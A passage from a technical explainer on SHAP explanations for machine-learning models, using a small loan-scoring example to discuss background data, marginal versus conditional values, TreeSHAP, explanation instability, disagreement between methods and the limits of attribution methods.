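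1/3 × (0.50 − 0.35) + 1/6 × (0.20 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.45) + 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0.075

which agrees with the table.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the choice of background data as part of the question rather than a technical setting. SHAP explains why an applicant scored below the average applicant if the background data include all applicants, but why they scored below the average approved applicant if the data include only approved ones. The two explanations may rank the features differently.

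### What the axioms promise

Shapley proved that his is the only rule with four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score minus the average. The reader gets an account of the whole gap, with no remainder.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. For the applicant with high income, low debt and long employment, income and debt get +0.225 each. One-feature LIME had to pick between them by chance.
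- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs. This makes it possible to explain a forest of trees one tree at a time.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list when they introduced SHAP. They kept efficiency under the name "local accuracy" and added consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's value can't fall. They left out symmetry, arguing that it followed from the rest, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that it doesn't, because always adding features in one fixed order also satisfies the list. In the loan model, adding debt, then employment, then income gives them values of −0.15, +0.10 and 0. These add up correctly, but income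 gets 0 only because it was added last. Putting symmetry back on the list fixes this.

Their more serious objection is that the axioms describe v, while the reader cares about f, the model. A reader who hears that unused features get zero will take "unused" to mean that the model ignores them. But the axiom covers only features that never change v, and a feature the model ignores can still change v, depending on how v fills in missing feature values.

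Symmetry has a similar limitation. Suppose a model adds two features, each equal to 1 or 2, and both are 2 in a given case. If 2 is rare for the first feature and common for the second, the first gets more credit, although the model treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it reasonable, because the rarer value is further from its feature's average and so explains more of why the case is unusual. They seem right, provided the reader knows that the values measure distance from an average.

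The rule also matches how people share out credit in a simple case. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 online workers that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because the patient had both a fever and a cough. The most common answer was to split the 60-point increase equally between the two symptoms, as SHAP does. This is evidence that people find SHAP's attributions plausible for a model with two features.

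### KernelSHAP

Three features make eight coalitions, and each new feature doubles the number, so d features make 2^d. The model has to be run on every background row for each coalition. With 30 features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes over 100 billion model evaluations.

KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. For each sampled coalition, it builds the filled-in inputs, queries the model and averages the outputs to get v(S). It then fits a formula that starts from a constant φ₀ and adds one φ for each feature present, by least squares with the weights

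π(S) = (d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when the fit uses these weights and includes every coalition. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the average score for the empty coalition and the applicant's score for the full one. Among the rest, very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014. In the loan model, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones each get 1/3, and the fit again returns +0.075, −0.225 and +0.10.

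LIME runs the same kind of regression but gives more weight to inputs close to the case, and its formula need not match the model's score for that case. With equal weights, LIME's formula gives our applicant 0.45, while the model gives 0.3. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, an early version of the work, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared the two sets of weights on a decision tree with ten features. The choice of weights changed both the size and the direction of some effects.

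The coefficients also mean different things. LIME gives long employment +0.20 because it compares the applicant with someone who has been in their job for a short time. SHAP gives +0.10 because it compares the applicant with the average of the background applicants, half of whom also have long employment.

In Lundberg and Lee's tests, KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than averaging over a random sample of feature orders. But it is still slow. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining predictions for 9,000 borrowers, with ten features and 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

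### Marginal or conditional

So far, the background rows have supplied the missing features without regard to the known ones. Shapley values computed this way are called marginal (or interventional). Conditional (or observational) values instead use only rows that match the applicant on the known features, so v(S) is the average score of people who share those feature values. The two kinds of Shapley values are equal when the features are independent.

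Now suppose income and debt are correlated, so that 40% of applicants have high income and low debt, 40% have low income and high debt, 10% are high in both, and 10% are low in both. Long employment is equally common in every group. The average score rises to 0.44, so our applicant's score is 0.14 below average.

| Filling in | Score when only high income is known | High income | High debt | Long employment | Sum |
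|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | +0.03 | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Conditional | 0.68 | +0.12 | −0.36 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

The marginal version pairs high income with debt values from all applicants, half of whom have low debt. The conditional version uses only applicants with high income, 80% of whom have low debt. Income therefore gets credit as a sign of low debt in the conditional version, and the applicant's high debt gets a larger penalty.

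Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition. They separate the applicant's real circumstances from the numbers that go into the model. In real life, income and debt move together, but anyone can enter a different number for one without changing the other, and the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. An explanation of the model should therefore change inputs independently.

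They support this with a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each feature +0.25. The marginal version gives +0.50 to the feature that the model uses and nothing to the other. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing when they trained a linear model of diabetes progression on real data. The model used three of ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the seven that the model ignored. Someone checking a model for fairness could therefore wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

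Conditional Shapley values can also have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y with three equally common cases, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Raising y always raises the output, yet the Shapley value of y is about +16 for (1,0) and −8 for (1,1), because x is more likely to be 0 when y is 1.

Conditional Shapley values are also hard to estimate. If an applicant's value for every feature is unique in the data, as income recorded to the cent might be, then knowing any one feature identifies the applicant, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Counting similar rows as matches avoids this, but the estimates then depend on how similar a row must be to count.

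The marginal version has a different weakness, because it queries the model about cases that can't occur. If high income always comes with low debt in the bank's records, and low income with high debt, then replacing 0.6·I·D with 0.6·I leaves every real applicant's score unchanged. But for someone with high income and low debt, the marginal values change from +0.15 for each feature to +0.30 for income and 0 for debt. The difference comes entirely from queries about people who don't exist. Janzing and colleagues could rightly reply that these are two different models, but training data doesn't show how a model should behave on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary, and they still affect the explanation of a real person. The conditional version gives +0.15 to each feature under both models.

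Experiments have not settled the dispute between marginal and conditional SHAP values, because the scoring tends to favour one version by definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is how the marginal value is defined for such models. Chen and colleagues ran loan and gene experiments, which favoured different versions. In the loan experiment, they ranked each borrower's features by SHAP value, reset them to the mean one by one, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. Their model was linear, so each feature's marginal value was exactly the fall from resetting it, and the marginal version was bound to win. The experiment does show how much reduction in predicted risk a borrower could miss by following the conditional ranking.

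Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that difficulties of this kind count against using Shapley values as measures of importance at all. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, one as "true to the model" and the other as "true to the data", and think it can be useful even to credit a feature the model ignores. They trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the conditional version still gave the index some importance because it correlates with features the model uses. If the missing feature were ethnicity, an auditor might want to know that the model's output is associated with it, although this would not show that the model takes ethnicity as an input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler checks of correlation can reveal the same association.

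In the gene experiment, which simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they also found a faster way to spread credit over correlated features. They trained the model with Elastic Net, a kind of regression that tends to share weight among such features, and the marginal version recovered more of the 40 genes than it had with a sparser model. Training took seconds, while preparing the conditional values for the sparser model had taken six hours.

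*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that marginal values count only a feature's direct effect on the output, and offers a causal version that also counts indirect effects. If high income enables people to pay off debt, the causal version also credits income with its indirect effect through debt. If a third factor drives both income and debt, the causal and marginal versions give the same values in a linear model. But someone has to supply the causal diagram, and a lender may not know it.

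The marginal version of SHAP is the better default for explaining a refusal to a loan applicant, but it is less trustworthy the more strongly the features are correlated.

### TreeSHAP and faster estimates

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable AI for Trees* that computing Shapley values exactly is intractable for models in general (it is NP-hard), but tractable for tree-based models such as random forests and boosted trees. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, sends the applicant down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way. It makes a single pass through each tree, instead of one for every coalition, by tracking what share of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf.

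The time for T trees with up to L leaves and depth D therefore grows as T·L·D², while the direct method's time grows as T·L·2^d for d features. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Because the method does not use sampling, it gives the same result every time.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for its own value function, which differs from the two above. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces this difference to a hidden assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest. When they aren't, TreeSHAP's values depend on how the tree happens to be built.

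Suppose, for example, that in the correlated version of the loan model one tree handles employment and another handles the combination of income and debt. If the second tree splits on income first, TreeSHAP gives our applicant +0.12 for income and −0.36 for debt, which are the conditional values. If it splits on debt first, TreeSHAP gives +0.03 and −0.27, which are the marginal values. Both versions of the second tree produce identical scores for everyone. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar pair of trees and finds that even the top-ranked feature differs for a sizeable part of the data. It also proves that in general TreeSHAP's values approach neither the marginal nor the conditional ones, however much data there is.

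A second version, interventional TreeSHAP, takes a set of background rows and computes marginal values that are exact for those rows. It gives the same values for any two trees with the same outputs, and by 2023 it had become the software's default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated, so the name "TreeSHAP" alone doesn't identify what was computed. The interventional version takes longer with every added background row, and the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. Filom and colleagues avoided this extra time for CatBoost models, in which all the splits at one level of a tree use the same feature and threshold. They compute the values for every leaf in advance, using the whole training set.

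For other kinds of model, newer estimators aim for more accuracy per query. Leverage-score sampling chooses better coalitions, and compress-then-explain chooses better background rows by picking a small set that resembles the full data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of SHAP with fraud analysts and other reviewers. They trained a separate model in advance to output the SHAP values directly, so a new case needs only one pass, which is fast enough for payment systems that must respond in milliseconds. This adds another approximation. In the version that sets absent features to zero, the top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in about 90% of cases.

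## Why SHAP explanations vary, and why methods disagree

When the background data contained all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers, SHAP gave the applicant (1,0,1) +0.075 for high income, −0.225 for high debt and +0.10 for long employment. If the bank instead compares the same applicant only with low-debt applicants, half of whom have high income and half of whom have long employment, the values become +0.15, −0.45 and +0.10. Income now contributes more than employment, although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

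| Background data | Average score | High income | High debt | Long employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of applicant | 0.35 | +0.075 | −0.225 | +0.10 |
| Low-debt applicants only | 0.50 | +0.15 | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| One applicant with none of the three advantages | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

All four explanations are exact, but each divides the gap between 0.3 and a different average, so each explains a different comparison. High debt lowers the model's output for this applicant by 0.60 compared with approved applicants, but has no effect compared with someone who also has high debt.

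The last row uses a single reference case, or baseline, in place of a set of rows. This takes little compute because the model runs only once for each coalition. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that tabular data rarely offer a neutral baseline, and that choosing zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions. In the loan model, for example, a baseline of zeros describes an applicant with high debt, not a neutral one.

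*OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on neural networks that model physical systems, advises reporting the baseline alongside the attribution. It compared two baselines on two physics problems and found little difference in measured faithfulness, so a faithfulness score may not help anyone choose between them. *RelShap* (2026) says the choice of background data has a negligible effect as long as the data have the same distribution as the training set. This is consistent with the table, because three of its four backgrounds are deliberately unrepresentative.

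### Noise from sampling the background

Using every training row as background is often too slow, so people draw a random sample, commonly of 100 rows. The SHAP values then depend partly on which rows are drawn. For our applicant, income's SHAP value is 0.3 times the share of background rows with both low income and low debt, and employment's is 0.2 times the share with short employment. If we draw 100 rows at random from the full population, these shares vary enough for income to overtake employment in about 6% of samples. With 1,000 rows, this practically never happens. A larger sample reduces this noise, but the values will still differ between a comparison with all applicants and one with only low-debt applicants.

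Hwang and colleagues measured explanation multiplicity, their term for how much SHAP explanations vary when everything is meant to stay the same. They varied two kinds of random seed. The model seed controls training, so changing it produces a different model for the same task. The explainer seed controls which background rows SHAP draws, while the model stays fixed. They tested five types of model on four data sets: 392 people in a diabetes study, 988 German loan applicants, about 46,000 people in US census data, and 45,000 borrowers from the credit-scoring competition Give Me Some Credit. In the main experiments, they ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows, giving ten pairs of explanations for each person.

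Changing the model seed generally altered explanations more than changing the explainer seed on the two small data sets, but less on the two large ones. These two kinds of variation call for different responses. When retraining changes an explanation, both versions may be correct because the models differ, but when an explanation changes and only the background sample is different, at least one version must be inaccurate.

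The explanations looked stable or unstable depending on how Hwang and colleagues compared them. They measured the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP values, and almost no pairs were further apart than a reference distance they set by simulating attributions that vary at random. But people usually read SHAP as a ranking. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, the top three features were not the same in 24% of pairs on the census data, 28% on the German loans, 30% on diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

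The loan model shows how both results can be true. One possible sample of 100 rows gives our applicant +0.090 for income, −0.210 for debt and +0.088 for employment. These values are a distance of only 0.024 from the full-population values, yet income and employment have changed places. Switching to low-debt applicants causes the same change in the ranking but moves the values ten times as far. The ranking depends on whether the values change by more than the gaps between features, so a small change can reorder features whose values are close.

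Even the top-ranked feature can change between runs. With the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and for 67.7% of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. The likely cause is the background rows rather than coalition sampling, since KernelSHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features. On the German loans and the diabetes data, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs.

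Better sampling reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Choosing the background rows by compress-then-explain reduced the 42.9% to 32.0%. Raising the number of random background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49% to 19%. On the German loans, some disagreement remained even with the whole training set as background, because KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions of 16 features. Conditional Shapley values also varied between runs, though somewhat less. On the diabetes data with the FT-Transformer, their top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for marginal values.

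### K-means backgrounds

K-means also shortens the background. It groups similar rows into clusters and keeps one typical case for each. These cases hardly change between runs, so the explanations are very stable. Hwang and colleagues compared them with explanations that used the full training set. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed noticeably from the full-data ones in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-means, but in only 6% when it consisted of random rows.

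A summary of typical cases leaves out unusual ones, and SHAP values can depend on those. In the correlated version of the loan model, most applicants have either high income and low debt or low income and high debt. If a summary keeps only these two types, our applicant's SHAP value for income falls from +0.03 to 0 in every run, because the +0.03 comes entirely from background applicants with low income and low debt.

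Hwang and colleagues call the gap a divergence, not an error, because an explanation that uses K-means can be interpreted as comparing the applicant with a simplified population. But a lender who chose K-means to save time probably wanted a comparison with its actual customers, and for that purpose the explanation would be wrong.

### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). However, rankings also changed substantially for confident predictions, and on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

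This is probably because only 6.7% of the borrowers in that data set had serious payment problems. A confident prediction that someone will repay is therefore close to the average prediction, so SHAP has only a small difference to divide among the features. The resulting values are small and close together, and a little noise can reorder them.

In one case, the model gave a German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed loan size, existing credits and loan duration as the main reasons, while another listed savings, checking account status and credit history. No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant was far from typical, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. But a rejected applicant who sees only one run can't tell whether other runs would give the same reasons.

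### How the features are encoded

SHAP values also depend on data preparation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant in a data set where most people are older. Her age is unusual, so replacing it with ages from the background data can change the model's output a lot. If the lender records only whether people are under 50, she falls in the same group as most applicants, so her age appears to matter less.

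A real example comes from US census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Dividing age into 12 bins of equal width and replacing each person's age with the median age in their bin moved age down to fifth place, with a value of 0.37, even though the model stayed the same.

In other experiments, they retrained the model after each change to the data, and age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking for some people. This is weaker evidence of a problem with SHAP, because a model trained on coarser ages may really use age less.

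A company could use binning to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature without changing the model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues wrote a program to search for bin boundaries that would move age down the importance ranking. They required the SHAP values to add up to the model's original decision for at least as many people as with equal-width bins, and this share was never below 88%. Merging racial categories also worked. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. An auditor who receives only the prepared data would see no sign of the change, so the researchers recommend that audits also cover data preparation.

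### SHAP and LIME on the same 120 people

LIME might be less sensitive to encoding, since it explains predictions differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested this with a random forest that predicts income from census data. The study kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP and LIME then explained the predictions for the same 120 people in each of these six conditions.

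The study compared each shift in age's attribution with a noise floor, the amount the attribution changes when the same method runs again. KernelSHAP's shift exceeded its floor in all six conditions, by a factor of 2.4 to 59, while LIME's did so in only two.

The factor of 59 is large mainly because KernelSHAP had so little noise. The typical shift in that condition was about 5% of the total attribution. In every condition, the typical person kept the same top three features, and the median correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.979. The choice of bins therefore mattered mainly to readers who needed age's exact contribution rather than just the top three features.

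Hwang and colleagues found the reverse on Give Me Some Credit, where the values hardly changed but the feature rankings did. The two findings are compatible if the leading features' values were further apart in the random forest than in the FT-Transformer. Judging stability therefore requires checking both the values and the rankings.

The study offers three possible reasons for KernelSHAP's stronger response:

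- SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction has to show up in some feature's value. LIME can absorb it in the constant of its formula.
- LIME fitted a straight line to the original ages, while the binned model's output changed in steps. A line may smooth the steps away.
- LIME was several times noisier, and the noise may hide a real effect.

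If either of the last two is right, LIME only looks robust. The experiment can't separate the three.

The study also can't show how much of KernelSHAP's response is a flaw. With three equal-width bins, the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. The study proves that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the explanation it would give for a 29-year-old compared with a background whose ages have been rounded in the same way. The model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but its exact probabilities also shifted, and a faithful explanation should reflect those shifts. The study covers only one feature, one data set and one type of model. Each comparison before and after binning reused the same random draws, whereas the noise floor came from different draws. A result below the floor therefore means that binning matters less than rerunning KernelSHAP with new draws, though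 it may still have some effect.

Small changes to the case can disturb the rankings much more. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, made slightly altered copies of cases from five data sets and kept those for which a neural network's prediction stayed the same. The average correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.09 to 0.36 for SHAP and 0.18 to 0.56 for LIME. DeepLIFT, a method that uses the network's internal structure, scored 0.79 to 0.98. The gap is large, but this measure counts a swap between two trivial features as heavily as a swap at the top. Sampling noise in SHAP and LIME may also account for part of the gap.

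### The disagreement problem

Many people use a second method to guard against a misleading explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Nearly all of them (24) thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Many also compared particular pairs of features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these checks, where lower values mean more disagreement.

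For our applicant, LIME with its default kernel width and all eight inputs included gives −0.34 for high debt, +0.26 for high income and +0.20 for long employment. SHAP instead ranks employment above income.

| Measure | What it counts | LIME and SHAP on the loan applicant, top three features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods list | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.33 |
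| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 1.00 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both list with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of chosen features | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

With only three features, any two methods have the same top three, so perfect feature agreement is uninformative. Feature agreement drops to 0.50 if we count only the top two. Anyone claiming that two methods "agree" needs to state the measure and how many top features were compared.

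Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. One test used a neural network trained to predict whether COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, rates a defendant as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more features. In a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.

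On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a correlation of almost zero.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until adding more made no significant difference, and on the COMPAS data KernelSHAP used all 128 possible coalitions of features.

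### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of explanations, all for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two methods or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0%.

The participants' reasons had little to do with the model. A third concerned a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. Another 32% were that one explanation better fitted the participant's intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

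Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the conflict, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do, is 12 of these 14 people. That is reason for concern about common practice, but the sample is too small to give more than a weak estimate of how common the problem is.

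### Error or different questions

Two correct methods can disagree even on a model that anyone can read. Take the model 2a + b, and a case where a is average and b is 3 above average. A gradient method gives 2 for a and 1 for b, because that is how much the output changes per unit of each input. SHAP gives 0 for a and +3 for b, because only b differs from its average. Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations, which may well be true, but disagreement between methods isn't enough to show it.

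Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. One of the data scientists described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against, and called this a clear disagreement. It may have been. But if the applicant had never been bankrupt, a gradient method could correctly report that bankruptcy makes denial more likely, while SHAP correctly reported that this applicant's clean record made it less likely. A bar chart labelled "bankruptcy" doesn't show which of these effects is plotted.

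Disagreement between two explanations reveals an error when both estimate the same quantity. Two KernelSHAP runs on the same model, with rows drawn from the same population, should converge on the same values, so if they rank different features first, at least one run was too noisy. LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they have no common value to converge on.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but it changes the model being explained. Methods that agree can also still be misleading, as LIME and SHAP are when both give our applicant credit for a high income that made no difference to the score.

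## What a correctly computed SHAP value does not tell the reader

SHAP values can mislead readers even when they are free of sampling noise and computed with a well-chosen background. The applicant with low income, high debt and long employment, (0,0,1), scores 0.3. With all eight kinds of applicant as background, the exact SHAP values are −0.075 for low income, −0.075 for high debt and +0.10 for long employment. A reader who sees two negative bars of equal length may conclude that fixing either problem would help.

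| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | declined |
| Higher income only | 0.3 | declined |
| Lower debt only | 0.3 | declined |
| Higher income and lower debt | 0.9 | approved |

Income's SHAP value of −0.075 is an average over the orders in which we could learn the inputs. If we learn about income before debt, our guess drops by 0.15, and if we learn about debt first, income makes no difference. Only the second case shows this applicant what a higher income would do while the debt remains. Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect of changing one input is just one of the many contributions that a Shapley value averages.

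They also give an example with a single feature, where no interaction is possible. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x lowers it. But a reader who sees an above-average x with a positive SHAP value might conclude that a higher x would raise the output.

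Part of the problem is that SHAP compares the model's output with an average. Kumar and colleagues read SHAP values as answering "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output, and point out that there may be no case with that output. No applicant in the loan model scores 0.35, and the bank would decline anyone who did. Using only approved applicants as background gives a more relevant comparison, between 0.3 and their average of 0.8. The values for (0,0,1) become −0.30, −0.30 and +0.10, but raising income alone still achieves nothing.

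### Why the attribution can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, under which the values add up to the output minus the average. The result also requires a rich enough class of models, which roughly means that a model's behaviour near a case places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

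Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader decides between two claims about the model near one case, such as "a slightly higher income would raise the score" and "it would lower the score". Sensitivity is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and specificity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin, fair or biased, gets a sensitivity and a specificity that sum to 1. Under their theorem, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

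A correctly computed SHAP value does not tell the reader how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from €0 to €100,000, the applicant earns €50,000, and two models score people on income alone. Between €45,000 and €55,000, model A's score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6, while model B's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Everywhere else, both models give 0.3. Both give the applicant 0.5 and have an average score of 0.32, so income has a SHAP value of +0.18 in both. But a €4,000 raise would increase the applicant's score to 0.58 under model A and reduce it to 0.42 under model B. Any rule that uses only the SHAP value to predict whether the raise would help must give the same answer for both models, so it can be right for only one of them.

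The sign does not indicate the direction either. If both models gave 0.7 instead of 0.3 to everyone outside the €45,000–€55,000 range, the SHAP value would be −0.18 in both, although nothing near the applicant had changed. This happens because completeness ties the value to an average that includes distant inputs. Linearity extends the argument to many features. In a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, each SHAP value depends only on that feature's curve, so the same construction works on one feature at a time.

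The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like A or B. Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have seen explanation methods fail many times in practice. But the proof does not show how often SHAP misleads readers about ordinary trained networks.

The theorem does not apply if the reader knows that the model is linear, because dividing a marginal SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean then recovers the coefficient. The reader can also rule out model B if the bank guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score. But that may not be enough. In the loan model, raising any of the three features never lowers the score, yet the applicant (0,0,1) gains nothing from a higher income alone.

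The proof also assumes continuous inputs, so the loan model only illustrates the result. It covers marginal but not conditional SHAP. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces a method that avoids completeness and linearity, partly in response to these theorems. The proof does not apply to such a method, but this does not show that the method's scores are informative.

### Querying the model directly

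Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know and then test it on the model. For example, to find out whether slightly more income would raise an applicant's score, users can run the model on many inputs close to the applicant's and compare the outputs. Once the question is clear, repeated queries like these can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

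For the applicant (0,0,1), the first three queries to make are the three changes in the table above. Someone who tried only one change at a time would miss the pair that leads to approval, because a direct test shows only the effects of the changes it tries. With 30 yes/no features, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, or 4,525 queries in total. Including every set of four would raise the total to almost 32,000.

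### Shapley values as measures of importance

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that Shapley's rule was designed to divide a payoff among players, and features are not obviously players. For instance, it may be unclear how many there are. Suppose the bank stores each applicant's debt in two identical columns. For the applicant (0,0,1), conditional SHAP now assigns −0.05 to each debt column and changes income's value from −0.075 to −0.05. Debt as a whole appears twice as important as income, although the model gives every applicant the same score as before. If one column held a protected characteristic and the other an innocent-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures depending on whether they included both columns.

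One proposed solution gives priority to features that come earlier in a chain of causes, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the results then depend on how much the analyst knows about those causes. Switching to marginal SHAP would mean querying the model about people whose two debt columns contradict each other, so Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, which makes the explanations look fair.

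Their other mathematical objection is to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. It suits models that add up separate effects, but they argue that it has little justification for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of 0, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever their values. For example, three features with values of 1, 2 and 50 produce an output of 100, and each gets 33.3.

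This is defensible, since replacing any one of the three with its mean would bring the output to 0. But it doesn't help someone decide which feature to increase. Adding 1 to the first feature doubles the output, while adding 1 to the third raises it by only 2%.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a different objection, based on logic. It calls a set of feature values sufficient if fixing them guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its values makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

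Their example has four yes/no features. The model outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the case (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. The last three values guarantee this, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet the exact SHAP values are 0.1719 for the first feature and −0.1198 for each of the others. The irrelevant feature scores highest because fixing it at 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8.

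Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant models with four yes/no features and a yes/no output. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem occurred in about 10% of the roughly one million combinations of model and input, and an irrelevant feature outranked all the other features in only 0.16%. These figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice, because most of the 65,534 models are unlike anything that training would produce. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem is not limited to four features.

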